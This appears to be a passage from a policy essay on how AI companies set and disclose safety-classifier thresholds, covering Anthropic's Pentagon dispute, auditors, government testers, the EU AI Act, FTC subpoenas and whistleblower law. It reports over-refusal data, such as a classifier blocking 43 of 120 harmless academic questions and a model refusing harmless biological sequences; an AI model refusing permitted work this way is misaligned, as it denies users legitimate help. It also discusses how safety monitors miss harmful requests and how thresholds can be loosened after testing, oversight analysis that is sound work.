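Amodei argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records that each reveal little, and that no human staff could read in full. A model could combine them into a profile of each person. This is a serious gap in the law, but how to fill it is more a political question than a technical one, so the department's point about elections is stronger here.

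Neither argument entitles Anthropic to the government's business. The department could have ended the contract and bought from another company, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

How much harm Anthropic's limits prevented depends on what other suppliers allow. If a competitor's model does the same surveillance equally well, Anthropic's refusal sends the revenue to the competitor without protecting anyone. Similarly, Meta's identity checks in Taiwan pushed some scam ads into other countries.

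### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised these concerns. Under his January order, any company that has signed an AI contract since then has presumably accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term.

OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. In principle, a technical layer could protect people better than Anthropic's contract did, because software can block a request, which a contract can't do. Outsiders would need the full terms to judge OpenAI's layer, including whether it is allowed to block a lawful request and who can change it.

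Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results:

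| | California | Washington, DC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

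In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after the public announcements. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which it attributed in the memo largely to Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also set aside the wider ban on federal agencies and contractors, which she had blocked in March.

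The Washington judges did not dispute her reading of the older law, but the newer law is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could therefore count as a risk even if its motives were admirable. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and becoming a national security threat.

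Her warning also applies to other AI companies. Under the majority's ruling, a company that tells the department in advance what it won't permit may give the department grounds for a designation. A company that wanted military business could avoid this risk by setting no limits.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided in late November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

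### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract itself was a small loss. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. Anthropic was much smaller in February, but even then the contract can't have been a major part of its income.

The designation threatened far more:

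| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Defense Department agreement | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Partner that switched to a rival's model for a federal contract | Had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year |
| Business customers that contacted Anthropic with worries | More than 100 |
| Feared loss from defence contractors and related clients | 50–100% of that revenue |
| Feared loss of total 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" |
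| Customers who left, or who joined because of the refusal | Unknown |

The feared losses are Anthropic's own estimates and assume the whole ban stayed in force. The company had a reason to emphasise the damage because it was asking a court to stop the ban. Lin blocked the ban within a month, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

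But Amodei couldn't have known in February that a judge would step in. If he took Hegseth's threat seriously, he was risking billions of dollars to keep two clauses in a contract. In the threshold formula, this kind of threat raises G, the extra cost of a block, which raises the most profitable threshold. A customer who can punish a supplier can therefore push it to be much more lenient than the customer's own spending would justify.

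This makes the refusal stronger evidence of restraint than Anthropic's block on biology questions, which probably cost it fairly little. But giving in would also have hurt the company. Anthropic stresses safety to attract business customers, and it told the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders created the company. It might have lost credibility and staff.

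### What a risk factor is

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. US rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of the investment, called risk factors. If the prospectus leaves out an important risk or describes it misleadingly, investors who lose money can sue. A specific warning makes those suits harder to win, so lawyers tend to include almost anything that could go wrong, usually without saying how likely it is.

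A company can be held legally liable for what it writes in a risk factor, so a risk factor is fairly good evidence that the company recognises a pressure. It is very weak evidence of how the company will respond, because a warning that customers may leave over a safety policy would be equally accurate whether the company planned to keep the policy or drop it next month.

Statements about the past are more informative. Anthropic writes that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The business has therefore already faced such criticism.

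### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that restricting one customer can drive others away. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, whoever wins in court. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc adds that Anthropic fears selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and a return of the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June. The company says it will keep speaking out on AI policy, but that doesn't commit it to any particular limit on its models.

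Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also discusses Fable's data retention rules, which Anthropic introduced partly to detect slow attacks. He lists the rules among the reasons growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, along with disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI.

Anthropic seems least willing to accept delay. In Mowshowitz's reading, it tells investors that it won't slow AI development unless the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. A company under that pressure can still hold back a single model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but each delay would put it further behind in the race it describes.

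Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. If he is right, Anthropic emphasized different things to investors than to the judges, whom it told how much it stood to lose by keeping its limits. Anthropic had reason to slant its account for both audiences, so neither the prospectus nor the court filings should be used to measure its restraint.

Anthropic's other warnings give it reasons to set stricter limits. It says it could suffer if its safeguards fail to prevent misuse, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also relies on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and a few sales channels for much of its revenue. If a customer of that size demanded looser rules,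 far more revenue could be at stake than in the Pentagon's contract. It is not known whether any has done so.

Anthropic's rivals have disclosed little that can be compared with its filing. OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has published one, with 38 pages of risk factors to Anthropic's 93. We can learn almost nothing from the difference in length, because the companies run different businesses and legal filings are repetitive. SpaceX disclosed large legal risks from Grok, which permitted too much, while some of Anthropic's biggest political risks come from the uses it prohibits.

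Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second document covering those. Risk factors describe potential losses to the company and its investors, so even a disaster that killed many people appears as something that could "adversely affect our business". Anthropic could fully meet its legal duty to investors without publishing how many dangerous requests its classifiers miss.

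## Who can check an AI company's thresholds

Auditors, government testers, courts and employees may be able to find out what an AI company doesn't tell its investors about its classifiers. But a company could satisfy most of these checks without changing any threshold.

### The White House accord's auditors

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

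The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so some auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

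The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so an auditor could examine a filter like the one Anthropic put on biology questions. Mascellino doesn't list suicide or sexual images among the risks, though they are the subjects of the worst disputes over ChatGPT and Grok.

An auditor under the accord assesses whether the company's controls are working. If a company chooses to block only requests that are at least 95% likely to be harmful, and its software does so, the control is working. To assess the threshold itself, the auditor would also have to ask whether 95% was a reasonable choice. TD Bank's regulator was truthfully told that Zelle payments had "scenario based monitoring", but it didn't ask what the scenarios could catch.

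The government also has no penalty ready for a bad audit. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

### Paying the auditor without choosing one

The companies will hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. Philanthropy has paid for some independent assessments of AI, but that funding is unpredictable.

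*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) proposes that "auditees can pay but not select". The six companies could pay into a common fund, which would assign the auditors. This would work only if auditors couldn't also sell the companies other services, because an auditor hoping for a consulting contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

A company can fund a reviewer without corrupting it. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, and Just Security doesn't think this has compromised the Board's independence. The Board's harsh opinion on Meta's cross-check program supports that view. But Meta could reject the Board's recommendations, and rejected several, so an independent reviewer may still have little effect.

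### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a lab could see both how staff argue about a threshold and what they decide. Anthropic has announced a partnership on "embedded evaluation" with the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already had a large commercial relationship. They have formed a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff are to be trained on Claude, according to Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found something alarming, publishing it could hurt Accenture's sales.

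The evaluation still has some value, since Accenture also has a reputation to protect. But someone other than Anthropic and Accenture should be able to recheck a sample of the work.

### Government testers and the 30-day window

Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic tightened them in June. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

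A bad finding by government testers can lead to a more powerful response than one by any other tester, as when export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days. That power also makes abuse more dangerous. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, so a company might reasonably want published criteria for when a failed test leads to a ban.

Another weakness is that companies can change their thresholds after testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme under which companies can submit models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic loosened its biology filter 58 days after releasing Fable 5. A company could pass a test with a strict threshold and relax it two months later, perhaps for good reasons, without the testers ever seeing the version that most customers use. Anthropic has promised to share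 new safeguards that it builds in response to attacks, but this doesn't clearly cover changes that loosen existing safeguards.

### Do auditors have the skill and access?

According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, auditors learn too little by testing a model through its public interface, but labs are reluctant to give them its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because a thief could copy them.

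To check a threshold, an auditor needs the classifier's scores, a random sample of the requests it blocked and allowed, and a log of every change to its settings, but not the main model's weights. The sample would contain private conversations, so the auditor might have to read it on the company's premises.

Outsiders can easily measure wrongful blocks without special access. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and its classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, which is much closer to the real danger. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The tester warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, so the result describes it only at the time of the test.

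Misses are harder to measure, because the auditor needs dangerous questions and experts who can judge the answers. Some outside evaluators have both. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with the model's biological filters switched off. In OpenAI's own test, the model scored 55.5% on SecureBio's virology questions, while 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%.

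Switching off the filters is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't test the threshold. SecureBio could ask the same questions again with the filters on, and the difference between the two results would show how much dangerous help the filters stop.

### Why one error rate says little

A company can make either of a classifier's error rates look excellent by neglecting the other, since blocking everything eliminates misses and blocking nothing eliminates wrongful blocks.

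*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guard models on requests hidden in images. Two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, because they never received the images. They could tell harmful from harmless text, so the problem was coverage, which changing their thresholds would not have fixed.

A third guard, which could read images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests. Its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower on harmless requests designed to look suspicious, and at least 85 points lower on ordinary harmless ones. This implies that, at the same threshold, it wrongly blocked roughly 80% of the suspicious-looking requests and 12% of the ordinary ones. A company could therefore report a more flattering figure by testing only on ordinary requests.

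A model's score can also depend on how testers count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. It catches most toxins if refusals count as detections, but its detection rate is about ten times lower if testers leave refusals out. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused, so this choice didn't affect its score.

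### What the labs publish

Anthropic has come fairly close to publishing both rates for one family of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems by how many requests they refused in their first week of real use and how many serious vulnerabilities hired attackers found per thousand queries.

Neither figure is strictly an error rate. The first includes correct refusals, though these are probably a small share of ordinary traffic. The second depends heavily on the attackers' skill. But because Anthropic reported both for each system, readers can check whether improving one made the other worse.

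Anthropic published neither rate for Fable 5's biology filter, although it must have measured false positives to decide which blocks to charge for.

According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-5.6 include the recall of its safety monitor, which is the share of harmful cases the monitor catches. A fast classifier first flags the topic, and a slower model then decides whether to block the answer. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful cases that reached it, the whole system would catch only about 90%. OpenAI is therefore right to report recall for the whole monitor, but recall doesn't measure how often the monitor will interrupt a biology student.

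Disclosure takes a company little effort and can work quickly. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had buried its hidden limit on AI research in its system card, yet the outcry ended the secrecy within days. But a less embarrassing sentence might have gone unnoticed, and a company can clean up whatever it knows outsiders check, as Meta did with its Ad Library.

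### What a useful report would contain

Suppose a lab receives 10 million biology requests a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. It loosens its filter and publishes this:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks a request if the chance of malice is at least | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 20% (2 million) | 8% (800,000) |
| Malicious requests missed | 2% (20) | 5% (50) |
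| Revenue lost to wrongful blocks, per month | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Approved by | Head of safeguards | Head of safeguards; board committee informed |

The lab gains $600,000 a month and misses 30 more malicious requests, so it earns $20,000 for each additional miss. Outsiders can use this figure to argue about whether the trade is a good one.

Honest users also benefit. If each wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time, avoiding 1.2 million of them is worth another $1.2 million, which brings the total benefit to $60,000 per additional miss. If one miss in a million led to a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected harm would be $100,000 per miss, and the lab should keep the stricter filter. If the chance were one in two million, the expected harm would be $50,000, and the looser filter would be slightly better. Nobody knows this probability precisely, but the report at least shows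 that the decision depends on it.

The lab would also have to test enough requests. With only 100 malicious test requests, it would expect two misses before the change and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it would expect 20 and 50.

The last row matters because $600,000 a month is a strong temptation. Sales staff can supply the revenue estimate but shouldn't have a vote, a rule that opioid distributors had to accept. An auditor should also be able to see rejected proposals, to learn, for example, whether the head of safeguards refused the same change three times before approving it.

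### Would this help attackers?

Companies can object, with some reason, that publishing their thresholds would show attackers how to stay below them. If a lab disclosed that it missed 30% of harmful requests in a particular language, attackers would learn to try that language.

Overall error rates are much less dangerous to publish. An attacker who knows that the miss rate is 5% can infer that about one attempt in 20 may succeed, but not which one. Attackers can also learn a lot by sending requests and seeing what gets blocked, as seconds0 did with 120 questions. The threshold is nearly useless to someone who can't see the scores.

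Anthropic has already published more sensitive information than this. In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it lists dozens of activities that its classifiers are meant to block or allow. It also invites researchers to report ways around the classifiers. The company evidently decided that being open about its rules was worth the risk, although it left out the error rates.

A sensible compromise is to publish overall rates and give the breakdown by topic, language and method of attack only to auditors.

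### What the EU's AI Act can reach

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Public money pays for this work, so the evaluators don't depend on the company for their fees.

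The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue in each quarter of a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion. That could easily exceed the profit from a looser biology filter.

But the Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate. A company can write a long risk assessment that concludes its current threshold is acceptable, and the Commission then has to show that the assessment is inadequate. That would be much easier if the Commission had comparable error rates from several companies, because an unusually high miss rate would stand out.

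The Act's strictest duties also concern very large-scale risks, such as pandemics and major cyberattacks. They are hard to apply to a chatbot that handles one suicidal user badly, though that failure may break other laws.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC can obtain documents that no company would publish. In October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas came amid growing public concern about the most advanced models, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says a source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony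 from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Comparing a company's marketing with its safety documents could reveal that it advertised strong safeguards while its staff were loosening them to win back customers. The FTC could then accuse the company of deception, although a company can avoid that charge by promising less.

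The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has been honest about them. It has to show that a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Setting a threshold involves a similar comparison, since the benefits of a looser filter include fewer wrongful blocks. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can get an order that changes the company's conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

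### Lawsuits and excessive refusal

Victims' lawyers, who often work for a share of any damages, can also demand internal records. The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI describes how many of one teenager's messages the company's software flagged, and at what confidence levels. Few voluntary disclosures are that specific. Courts can also find weak safeguards unlawful. Just Security mentions a judgment that Meta broke New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act because its safety practices for children were insufficient.

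A company can limit what the public learns by settling a lawsuit early and keeping the documents confidential. It then pays for only that case and may keep the same threshold.

The usual objection to liability is that it makes companies refuse too much. Banks have closed accounts over money-laundering risk, and Anthropic interrupted more harmless coding after the government punished it for a single bypass. Both examples suggest the objection is justified, although neither involved a lawsuit by a victim.

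Making wrongful blocks expensive too is part of the answer. In the earlier example of a bank worried about launderers, the most profitable threshold was 1.5%. If the bank had to compensate honest customers, so that each wrongful closure cost it a further 500 instead of a further 50, the threshold would rise to 5.7%. A free and fast appeal would have a similar effect and would also produce data on mistakes.

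Courts could also judge how carefully a company chose its threshold, instead of holding it liable for every miss. A company that had measured both errors and could explain its choice would then have a good defence, unlike one that had never measured them.

### Employees who report a bad threshold

Employees can see what the other checks tend to miss, including why a threshold changed. The public learned about Meta's 95% rule and its revenue guardrail from internal documents. But a person who reports a problem may lose their career over it, so legal protection matters a lot.

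California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on the safeguards team would probably qualify, but a salesperson who saw an email about lost revenue might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the person who used it informed.

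The definition of catastrophe covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A loose filter on biological weapons could meet that definition, but a loose rule on suicide or sexual images almost certainly wouldn't, however many people it harmed one at a time. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes.

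The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned about through their work. This legal protection is unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco much if an American employer fires them.

Both laws work best when an employee can point to a broken rule or an extreme danger, and choosing a lenient threshold to make more money may involve neither. A company can set up every required reporting channel, treat its whistleblowers well and still say the threshold was a lawful business decision. If the company had to publish its error rates and its reasons for changing a threshold, an employee who knew that what it published was false would have a much clearer violation to report.
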